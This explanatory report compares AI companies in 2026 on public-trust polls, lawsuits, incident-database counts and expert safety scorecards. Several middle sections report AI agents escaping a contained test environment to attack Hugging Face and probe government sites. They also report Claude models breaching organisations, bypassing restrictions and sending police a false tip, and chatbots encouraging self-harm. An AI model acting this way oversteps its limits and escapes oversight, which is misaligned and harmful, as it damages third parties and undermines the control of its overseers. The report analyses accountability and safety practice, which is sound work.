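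Anthropic's small partisan gap is surprising, because the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Harris finished collecting its ratings on 3 March, which may have been too early to capture the full reaction. Fewer Republicans than Democrats know Anthropic, and those who do may know it as a maker of useful software and have no strong feelings about its dispute with the Pentagon.

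Morning Consult found that net trust in Gemini rose 6 points over the year to April 2026, while Anthropic gained 1.4 points and Apple's AI features 1.2. OpenAI lost 2.2 points, Meta AI 5 and xAI 5.5.

Net trust in xAI and Meta AI fell by similar amounts among all adults, but among people with an opinion of each company it fell much further for xAI. Only 20% of adults had an opinion of xAI, compared with 68% for Meta AI. If those shares were the same a year earlier, net trust among people with an opinion fell by about 27 points for xAI and 7 for Meta AI. The xAI figure is approximate because the company may have become better known during the year, but opinion of it clearly worsened a great deal.

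The same arithmetic could account for all of Anthropic's small gain in net trust. If another 5% of adults had formed an opinion of the company, and had split in the same proportions as those who already had one, its net trust would have risen by about 1.5 points without anyone changing their mind.

Voters in the co/efficient survey viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively, by margins of 20 to 42 points, but viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by 20 points on average. Only weeks earlier, Morning Consult had found positive ratings for Anthropic and OpenAI.

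The sample probably accounts for some of the difference. Among co/efficient's voters, 68% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in Pew's survey the following month, and 60% used AI tools rarely or never. In Verasight's survey, 36% used them less than once a month or never. The questions also differed, since a person can trust a company to do the right thing "some" of the time and still have a poor opinion of it. The exact ratings are therefore not very informative, but Google and Microsoft did better than OpenAI, Meta and xAI in both surveys.

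### The executives

In August 2026 several news sites reported that young Americans overwhelmingly distrusted the leaders of AI companies, citing a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked 1,088 people about nine executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and the answers as "trust" and "don't trust". Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. According to TechSpot, Altman followed at 31%, Musk at 30%, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta at 29%, Sundar Pichai of Google at 26% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 24%. The two leaders of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the Pentagon and the immigration authorities, came last.

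Everyone in the poll was between 18 and 34, as Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* states. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, omits the age limit and presents the result as evidence about the public. Young adults do not represent the wider public well here. In Morning Consult's tracking, average net trust in AI brands was 4.1 among Generation Z and 17.7 among millennials, who are only slightly older.

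The larger problem is that the published results have no category for people who don't know, since the "trust" and "don't trust" shares for each executive add up to 100%. Someone who has never heard of Amodei can hardly say they trust him, so they are counted among those who don't. In Verasight's survey, 41% of adults under 30 had not heard of Claude, and even more would not recognise Amodei's name.

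CNBC's poll can't establish whether young people trust Altman more than Amodei. It found that 31% trusted Altman and 24% trusted Amodei, but Altman is probably better known. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of the sample knew who Altman was and 50% knew who Amodei was, and that only people who knew each man said they trusted him. Then 39% of those who knew Altman would trust him, compared with 48% of those who knew Amodei.

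The co/efficient survey put Amodei and Altman in the opposite order, with Amodei at −33 and Altman at −51. Nadella was at −3 and Zuckerberg at −66. But if voters could decline to give an opinion, those who did would pull a score towards zero, so being unknown may have helped Amodei. The other poll's format penalises obscure executives, so Amodei's true position relative to Altman is uncertain.

Zuckerberg's score is easier to interpret because nearly everyone has heard of Facebook. It was the lowest of the four that Veleonis published. Nadella did best in both polls, although he is much less famous than Musk or Zuckerberg. Respondents who knew that he ran Microsoft may have been rating the company rather than him.

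### Distrust that started elsewhere

In a post that Common Dreams (2026) reported in August, Amodei wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", that its causes went back decades and that AI was "just the latest iteration of it". This explanation of the numbers is convenient for the head of an AI company because it puts most of the blame on other people, but it is largely right for some companies.

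The public distrusted Meta before AI became a major part of the company's public image. In the 2024 Axios Harris Poll, Meta scored 59.6, X 58.8 and TikTok's owner ByteDance 60.7, all in the range Harris calls "very poor". OpenAI scored 71.8, and Google's parent company and Microsoft each scored above 77. Axios traced the distrust of Facebook and Instagram to the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and to the 2020 advertising boycotts.

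Attitudes to Meta's AI still appear to come mostly from the company's older products. Only 11% of the people in Verasight's survey who knew any AI tool had used Meta AI in the previous month, but more Americans had an opinion of it than of any other AI brand in Morning Consult's tracking. It was also the only one that a majority of people who don't use AI had a view on, and they can't have got that view from using the chatbot. Russell Brandom, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, argues in an essay quoted by Common Dreams that people's experience of social media is a large part of why they resist what the same executives now want to do with AI.

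Verasight's respondents also viewed social media companies more negatively than AI companies. 51% said social media companies did more harm than good and 16% said the opposite, compared with 37% and 27% for AI companies. A developer that people associate with both will tend to have a worse reputation than one they associate only with AI, whatever its safety record.

Distrust of Musk's companies is harder to interpret because it may have several overlapping sources. People may dislike X as a social network, dislike Musk for his support of President Trump, or object to how Grok behaves. The co/efficient survey combined "X/xAI" in a single item, so its result can't even separate dislike of X from objections to Grok.

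A gap between the parties doesn't on its own show that people dislike a company because of its owner's politics. OpenAI and Nvidia have gaps too, and neither has an owner as closely tied to one party as Musk. Harris suggests a more general cause, the Trump administration's embrace of AI as a source of American economic strength. If that made Democrats cool towards all AI companies, xAI would have a gap even if nobody cared who owned it.

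Verasight told half its sample that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund, and told the other half that the senator was Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Pollsters could measure the effect of Elon Musk's name in the same way, by asking one random half about "Grok" and the other about "Elon Musk's Grok". The result would understate the effect, because many people in the first group already know who owns Grok.

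An earlier reputation explains much less of the public's distrust of OpenAI. The company had no social network when ChatGPT made it famous in 2022, and few people outside the technology industry had an opinion of it before then. People have learned most of what they dislike about OpenAI since then, but they may be worried about their jobs, their data or their children's homework rather than safety.

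Morning Consult asked about such reasons in May 2026, but only for American AI companies as a group. The most common complaint, at 39%, was that people had used the companies' products to spread misinformation or fake content, followed by the threat to jobs at 38%. A third said the companies dismissed or played down legitimate concerns about AI's risks, and 31% said they were moving too fast. Only 20% said there was a real risk of the companies' products ending human civilisation, which tied for last among the 16 statements.

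Some of these complaints are about AI, while others, such as misinformation and the misuse of personal data (33%), are familiar from arguments over social media. The complaints closest to what specialists mean by safety are that a company plays down risks or moves too fast. Both are about how cautious the company is, which a survey question on the safety of individual companies would need to cover. Only 13% agreed that the companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products could do.

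In a Verasight survey, 43% of respondents thought the rules proposed by AI companies were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. A company that calls for regulation may therefore get little credit for it. This cynicism matters most to Anthropic, whose public identity is built on safety.

The same survey asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe. The government got 30%, Anthropic got 14%, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Among those who chose, about a third preferred Anthropic. On a more general question about whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in disputes over safety, 49% chose the government and 15% chose the companies. About a quarter of those with a view therefore sided with the companies.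 Anthropic may have slightly more credibility on safety than its industry does, but the first question was about trust and the second was about who should have the final say, and most people had no opinion about the particular case.

### After the summer of 2026

CNBC's poll came out in mid-August, about a month after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and seems to be the closest thing to a company-by-company safety question since then. Young adults ranked OpenAI's Sam Altman as the second most trusted of the nine executives. They evidently weren't singling him out over the incident, though many may not have heard of it, and some may have answered before the news came out.

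The larger polls that followed asked about the industry as a whole. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of Americans were worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In Quinnipiac University's second AI poll of the year, published on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

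YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November, also covers "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group. Such questions can track distrust of the industry, but they give a company that causes an incident the same score as one that avoids it.

Morning Consult's daily tracking could show whether the public draws that distinction. If the Hugging Face attack damaged OpenAI in particular, OpenAI's net trust among people with an opinion should have fallen more than Gemini's or Copilot's after July. If all the brands fell together, Americans were probably blaming AI in general. The figures in Morning Consult's May report stop at the end of April, before any of this happened.

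## Incidents, investigations and lawsuits by company

State officials have singled out OpenAI much more clearly than the public has. Between June and November 2026, eleven American states sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT or of the company's experiments. OpenAI also leads most counts of AI incidents, partly because so many people use and recognise ChatGPT. Anthropic had a bad year too, though the company itself reported much of the bad news.

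### OpenAI

Doubts about OpenAI's attitude to safety began inside the company. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and took him back five days later after most employees threatened to leave. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's work on controlling future superintelligence, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

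The lawsuits over users' deaths are more serious. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Zane Shamblin, 23, also died by suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI in November 2025. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports the Oregon attorney general's account of both cases. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Raine from leaving signs that might have led someone to stop him.

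Other cases involve violence against third parties. In February 2026 an attacker killed five children and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had earlier flagged the suspect's conversations about gun violence, and the company had reviewed them and banned the account. It did not alert the police because it saw no credible and imminent threat, according to the *OpenAI* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. The complaint is mainly about how OpenAI handled the warning rather than what its chatbot said.

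Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI in June 2026. He accused the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, providing information to school shooters and addicting young users, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued on 14 October. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established these allegations.

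A Reuters story carried in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) called the October suits the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company. It also called the eight states bipartisan, which is true only because of Arizona, since the other seven attorneys general are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

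Eight of the eleven states that sued OpenAI used the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in their complaints. It therefore makes more sense to treat the eleven state lawsuits as four decisions to sue, by Florida, the group of eight, California and Oregon. The Canadian province of British Columbia also sued OpenAI, in September.

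Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion. Freedom Bunker cites a local broadcaster's report that the state based this figure on the number of Oregon children who use ChatGPT or have access to it. If so, the size of the claim depends on how many children the chatbot reaches as well as on its behaviour.

Most of these suits concern harm to users rather than what researchers call loss of control. But several states have also used their suits to challenge how OpenAI develops AI. The eight states want courts to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. In September, Florida asked the judge in its case to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the court had not ruled by mid-November. Although Congress has not passed a pause on AI development, these suits could impose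 a partial one on OpenAI under state consumer-protection law.

OpenAI says it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack, and that states should write rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". After Florida's request, a spokesperson said OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The company had also paused some training for two weeks in August.

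Oregon has some evidence that those protections are inadequate. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens, the version OpenAI introduced in August 2026. The chatbot offered no source of help in 25% of its responses to more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. That is a poor result for a product made for teenagers, but testers would need to give the same prompts to Gemini, Claude, Grok and Meta AI to show whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors.

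### The Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the closest of these cases to loss of control. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a research environment meant to contain them and reached the internet. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

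California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI told the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping. One of the legal claims is public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), which means conduct that interferes with the health or safety of the community. States have used the same claim against opioid manufacturers.

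Bonta argues in his complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. He dismisses the popular story of a machine that went rogue as science fiction. His argument makes the case easier to judge, since a court can assess a company's precautions without deciding how an AI system arrived at its behaviour. It also brings loss of control into ordinary law. If the state is right, the agents escaped human control because people at OpenAI were careless, and other developers could be careless in the same way.

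Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack in September, Axios reported. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites, which led Anthropic to check its own records.

### Anthropic

In its first clash with the government in 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. This dispute would count against Anthropic's safety record in a simple tally of official actions, even though the government complained that the company was too cautious.

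Anthropic's own reports did more damage to that record. On 30 July, ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests since April. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's systems and a database with several hundred rows of live data, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page.

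Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have and bypassed restrictions on public data, in some cases on federal, state and local government websites. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

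Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that the White House responded the same day by requiring AI companies to notify anyone affected by an incident and to deal with the cause. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, describe this as a more active stance from an administration that had mostly let companies police themselves.

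*Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic found these cases by reviewing records of its models' activity after OpenAI's admission about government websites. A company that did no such review would have had nothing to disclose and might have looked safer.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September also put Anthropic in the headlines, but he warned about all the leading laboratories, so it would be odd to count the incident against Anthropic alone.

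### xAI, Meta and Google

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI deleted the posts and apologised. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs. In January 2026, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations.

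Ofcom and the Commission acted under laws written for online platforms, so they could investigate X as a social network. Those laws are harder to apply to a chatbot that isn't part of a social network. This is one reason xAI attracted so much official attention in Europe despite having relatively few users.

In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the story ran. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a summary of recent additions to the AI Incident Database, includes two incidents from 2026 involving Meta's own AI tools. In March an internal agent reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it, and in May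 a support chatbot reportedly helped people take over well-known Instagram accounts.

The most serious AI safety lawsuits against Google concern chatbots made by another company, Character.AI, which play characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued both companies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Google had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. Whether these cases belong in Google's total depends on how much responsibility someone assigns to a business partner.

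### Official actions compared

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven firms to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. The FTC (2025) said the orders were for a study with no specific law-enforcement purpose, so receiving one was not an accusation. The recipients included OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not Anthropic, probably because Claude is mainly a tool for work and Anthropic's terms require users to be adults.

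On 30 September 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported an FTC investigation into AI companies' conduct. An FTC official described the investigation as industry-wide, but two weeks later *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

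METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three organisations named in the probe were therefore the two developers that had disclosed the most about their agents' misbehaviour and an outside group that had studied it. The FTC may simply have gone to the organisations with relevant evidence, but other developers could still conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

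| Action | Date | Leading developers named | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC information orders | September 2025 | Google (as Alphabet), Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Companion chatbots and children | FTC |
| Florida lawsuit | June 2026 | OpenAI | Safety claims, harm to young users, violence | Hindustan Times |
| Lawsuits by eight states | October 2026 | OpenAI | Safety claims, self-harm, delusions, violence | Bernard and Hendrix |
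| FTC subpoenas | October 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Safety incidents | CBS News |
| California lawsuit | November 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack and safety claims | California Attorney General |
| Oregon lawsuit | November 2026 | OpenAI | Children's safety | Freedom Bunker |

OpenAI is named in all six rows of the table, and every other company in it appears once. The table leaves out foreign investigations, which would make xAI look worse, and social media cases, which would make Meta look worse. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta over its effects on young people, more than five times as many as joined October's action against OpenAI. Newsroom America puts the amount that campaign won from Meta at $942 million. Meta would rank first in a count of all official action over children's online safety, but very little of that action is about AI.

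Apart from California's lawsuit and the FTC's subpoenas, all the official cases in the table are mainly about harm to users rather than other safety concerns. Attorneys general know how to bring such cases and can point to victims whom a jury would understand.

Campaigners have gone further than officials by suing all the leading developers at once. On 12 November four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the SpaceX division that now includes xAI, from developing new models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they claim the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems. *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement by Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, also raises the spread of biological weapons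 as a concern.

The case is legally ambitious because California's unfair-competition law requires private plaintiffs to show a loss of their own. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. They also use the companies' warnings against them, so they have less to quote from executives who play down the danger in public. The warnings include Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly and Musk's remark about "civilization destruction", which Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* quotes.

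### Counts from incident databases

The AI Incident Database is the main source for incident counts by developer. Its editors distinguish an incident from a report, which is usually a news story, and one incident may have dozens of reports. They also label each company's role, such as the developer that built a system, the deployer that used it, or the harmed party.

These roles matter when counting a company's entries. The database's page for OpenAI lists the Hugging Face attack under "Incidents Harmed By", apparently because the attack also damaged OpenAI. Counting every entry on that page would mix cases in which OpenAI caused harm with cases in which it was harmed.

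MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses the same database, ranks OpenAI first with 14% of incidents since 2015 and Meta second with 10%. OpenAI's numbers rose sharply in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. MIT calculates these shares only among incidents linked to the ten most frequently reported developers, and "unknown" is probably one of the ten. MIT says the developer is unknown in almost half of all incidents, and if all ten were named companies, the other eight would have to average 9.5% each, almost as much as Meta, which seems very unlikely. If "unknown" is one of the ten, OpenAI accounts for roughly a quarter of the incidents with an identified developer.

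Makers of voice-cloning and image tools escape blame more easily than makers of chatbots, so the missing half is not a random sample. A voice-cloning scam seldom reveals which program the scammer used, whereas a chatbot conversation usually shows the product's name and stays on a phone or in an account where relatives and the police can find it. Meta may rank second partly because of scams on Facebook and Instagram that used other companies' tools.

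The incidents added from May to July 2026 show how much OpenAI's total depends on chatbots. Atherton's roundup lists 148 new incidents, 11 of them in a group about chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks. Nine of those 11 have titles that name ChatGPT or one of its models. Another group of 11, on AI agents and cybersecurity, involves a much wider mix of companies. It includes the Hugging Face attack, two incidents with Meta's own tools, a scam that used Gemini and a theft through a trading bot linked to Grok.

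Atherton warns against reading his roundup as a measure of how often a company was involved. The editors sometimes research one subject in depth, and this batch has many entries from Kosovo because Atherton decided to look there. Totals for past years also keep changing as editors add old cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

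The number of reports per incident is the closest measure here to a count of news stories, but it is a poor guide to severity. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, about five each. The database has 58 reports on a lawyer who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and 46 on a shooting at Florida State University whose suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. The entry for the Hugging Face attack has 12 reports. The entry on bias in Google's Gemini has 35, and the entry on a fatal fall linked to a Meta chatbot persona has one.

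Few people would rank those events in that order. The invented court cases were new and funny, and lawyers had a reason to read about them. The editors have also had more than three years to collect stories about those cases, compared with a few months for Hugging Face.

### User numbers

CIOL, an Indian technology news site, says ChatGPT was the tool named most often in 2025's incidents because so many people use it. The table below is a rough check of that explanation. For the first 122 incidents of the batch, it divides the number of titles in Atherton's list that name each company or its AI by the share of Americans who used the company's chatbot, according to Verasight's June 2026 survey.

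| Developer | Incidents, out of 122 | Used its chatbot in the past 30 days | Incidents per 10 points of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 45% | 2.4 |
| xAI | 5 | 8% | 6.3 |
| Google | 4 | 46% | 0.9 |
| Meta | 3 | 11% | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 9% | 1.1 |

OpenAI has the most incidents, but xAI has by far the most relative to its number of users. The incident counts are small and worldwide, while the survey covers only Americans who knew at least one AI tool. Still, Grok's rate would be about level with ChatGPT's only if three of its five incidents were removed. Meta's ratio means less because none of its three incidents involved ordinary use of its Meta AI assistant.

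The count also depends on whether subsidiaries are grouped under their parent company. Six more of the 122 incidents involve robotaxis from Waymo, which, like Google, is owned by Alphabet. Including them would give Alphabet ten incidents, one fewer than OpenAI. The database covers both a robotaxi on a flooded road and a chatbot that encourages suicide, though most people would not think of them as AI safety problems in the same sense.

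User numbers explain the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic reasonably well, but not the one between OpenAI and Google. About as many Americans in Verasight's survey had used Gemini as ChatGPT in the past month, yet all eleven states sued OpenAI. Part of the explanation may be that monthly use is too crude a measure. Someone who asks Gemini for a restaurant's opening hours counts the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours every night, and the lawsuits are about the second kind of user. The states' explanation is that OpenAI made ChatGPT too eager to please. Testing this would require comparing similar conversations with both chatbots, and the companies hold most of those.

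### Disclosure and fame

Counting only the incidents that outsiders discovered reduces the effect of companies' own disclosures. Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's agents, families revealed the deaths, X users saw Grok's posts, and journalists obtained Meta's chatbot rules. Anthropic's breaches and its false police tip became public only because the company looked for and reported them. By this measure, OpenAI still has the most serious record and Anthropic has almost no record.

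That is too kind to Anthropic. Its models did break into three organisations, and its honesty afterwards did not help the victims. But the comparison shows that Anthropic's place near the top of the 2026 news is weak evidence that its models misbehave more than Google's or Meta's. The White House's new rule could make the record fairer if every developer follows it, since companies would have to tell the victims. It would help more if someone also published the reports.

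OpenAI faces more lawsuits than other AI companies, but its own disclosures don't explain the difference. California sued it over an attack that Hugging Face discovered, and most of the other state cases rely on conversations that came to light after deaths or violence. Disclosures better explain the FTC's subpoenas, which followed months of admissions by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Fame is harder to correct for, because it affects how people describe an event as well as whether they report it. In its report on the non-profits' lawsuit, the Associated Press wrote that "OpenAI's ChatGPT" had hacked another AI company. ChatGPT is the name readers know, but according to California's complaint, the agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, which are different from the public chatbot.

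xAI attracts attention partly because of Elon Musk's fame. When its chatbot, Grok, insults people on his social network, X, journalists get a story with a celebrity, a screenshot and a political angle. Some of Grok's high rate of incidents must come from this, and some from its answers on X being public while most ChatGPT conversations are private. But publicity alone can't explain how serious Grok's public failures were. Grok praised Hitler, and officials investigated its sexualised images because the harm was easy to see.

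After these corrections, OpenAI still faces the most official action over AI in the United States, even if the eight coordinated lawsuits count as one. It also has the most incidents, but xAI has the most relative to its number of users. Anthropic ranks high mainly because of its own disclosures, and Meta leads only if older social media cases are included.

The lawsuits may widen OpenAI's lead in scrutiny, whatever happens to its products. Plaintiffs in American courts can demand internal emails and test records, and some of these usually become public. If eleven states obtain such documents from OpenAI and few obtain them from Google or Meta, journalists will have much more to write about OpenAI, and the incident database's editors will have more to add.

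## Expert scorecards and protest campaigns

OpenAI faces more official action over AI than any other American developer, but specialists who graded nine companies' safety practices in July 2026 ranked it second. Protesters worried about human extinction have mostly gone to the offices of the three companies with the best grades.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the five leading American developers, three Chinese ones (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and France's Mistral. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, from company documents, news reports, test results and a questionnaire. They sorted the indicators into six domains:

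- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders can test a model before release.
- Current harms (9) covers scores on safety tests, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers companies' written policies for handling catastrophic risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
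- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers what companies publish, how they report incidents and how they lobby on regulation.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the campaign group Encode. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew about and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It then averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

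| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
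| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3 points and OpenAI missed it by 0.02, so its fall from the previous edition may have been tiny. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is not meaningful. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed.

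Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes do not reflect conduct alone, because the new edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use. In the first edition in 2024, Anthropic led with a C and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

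Companies got their worst grades in existential safety, the domain most closely related to loss of control. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for it, and credited them mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. One reviewer argued that "detection is not prevention", objecting to the common plan of inspecting a model's inner workings for signs of trouble.

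The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if their systems became too dangerous. Some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

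All this evidence predates the Hugging Face attack in July, but the panel had already noticed a related weakness. OpenAI disclosed that many of its staff had been using one of its models before outsiders finished testing it, and the panel advised the company to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, but its grade in that domain might well be lower in the next edition.

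### What the grades reward

A company can earn a better grade by publishing more, even if its products are no safer. Meta came fourth overall but did worse than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on current harms, the domain that depends most on how products behave. It ranked above them because it scored better on its written safety framework, testing, governance and disclosures.

The five companies that answered the questionnaire ranked above the four that didn't. xAI had answered before, and fell three places when it didn't respond. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, and Grok's sexualised images gave reviewers a good reason to fail xAI on current harms regardless of its answers. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices private.

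The top four companies would keep their order without the information-sharing domain. Anthropic's average would fall to about 2.5, OpenAI's to about 2.2 and Google DeepMind's to about 1.8, while Meta's would stay near 1.3. However, what companies publish also affects their other grades, because reviewers relied on company documents to assess testing, frameworks and governance.

The institute also has its own campaign to promote. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, which the institute organised. The institute's money came largely from a 2021 donation of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, but his company xAI still received an F.

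Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. One indicator covers the removal of safeguards by users, which Mistral can't prevent because anyone can download and change its models. The complaint is fair for that indicator, but it doesn't explain why Mistral came last, since the three Chinese companies also release such models and all scored higher. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the questionnaire.

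### Other scorecards

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only what companies promise in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a vague one ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and a company that copied the best provision for every criterion would have scored 51%.

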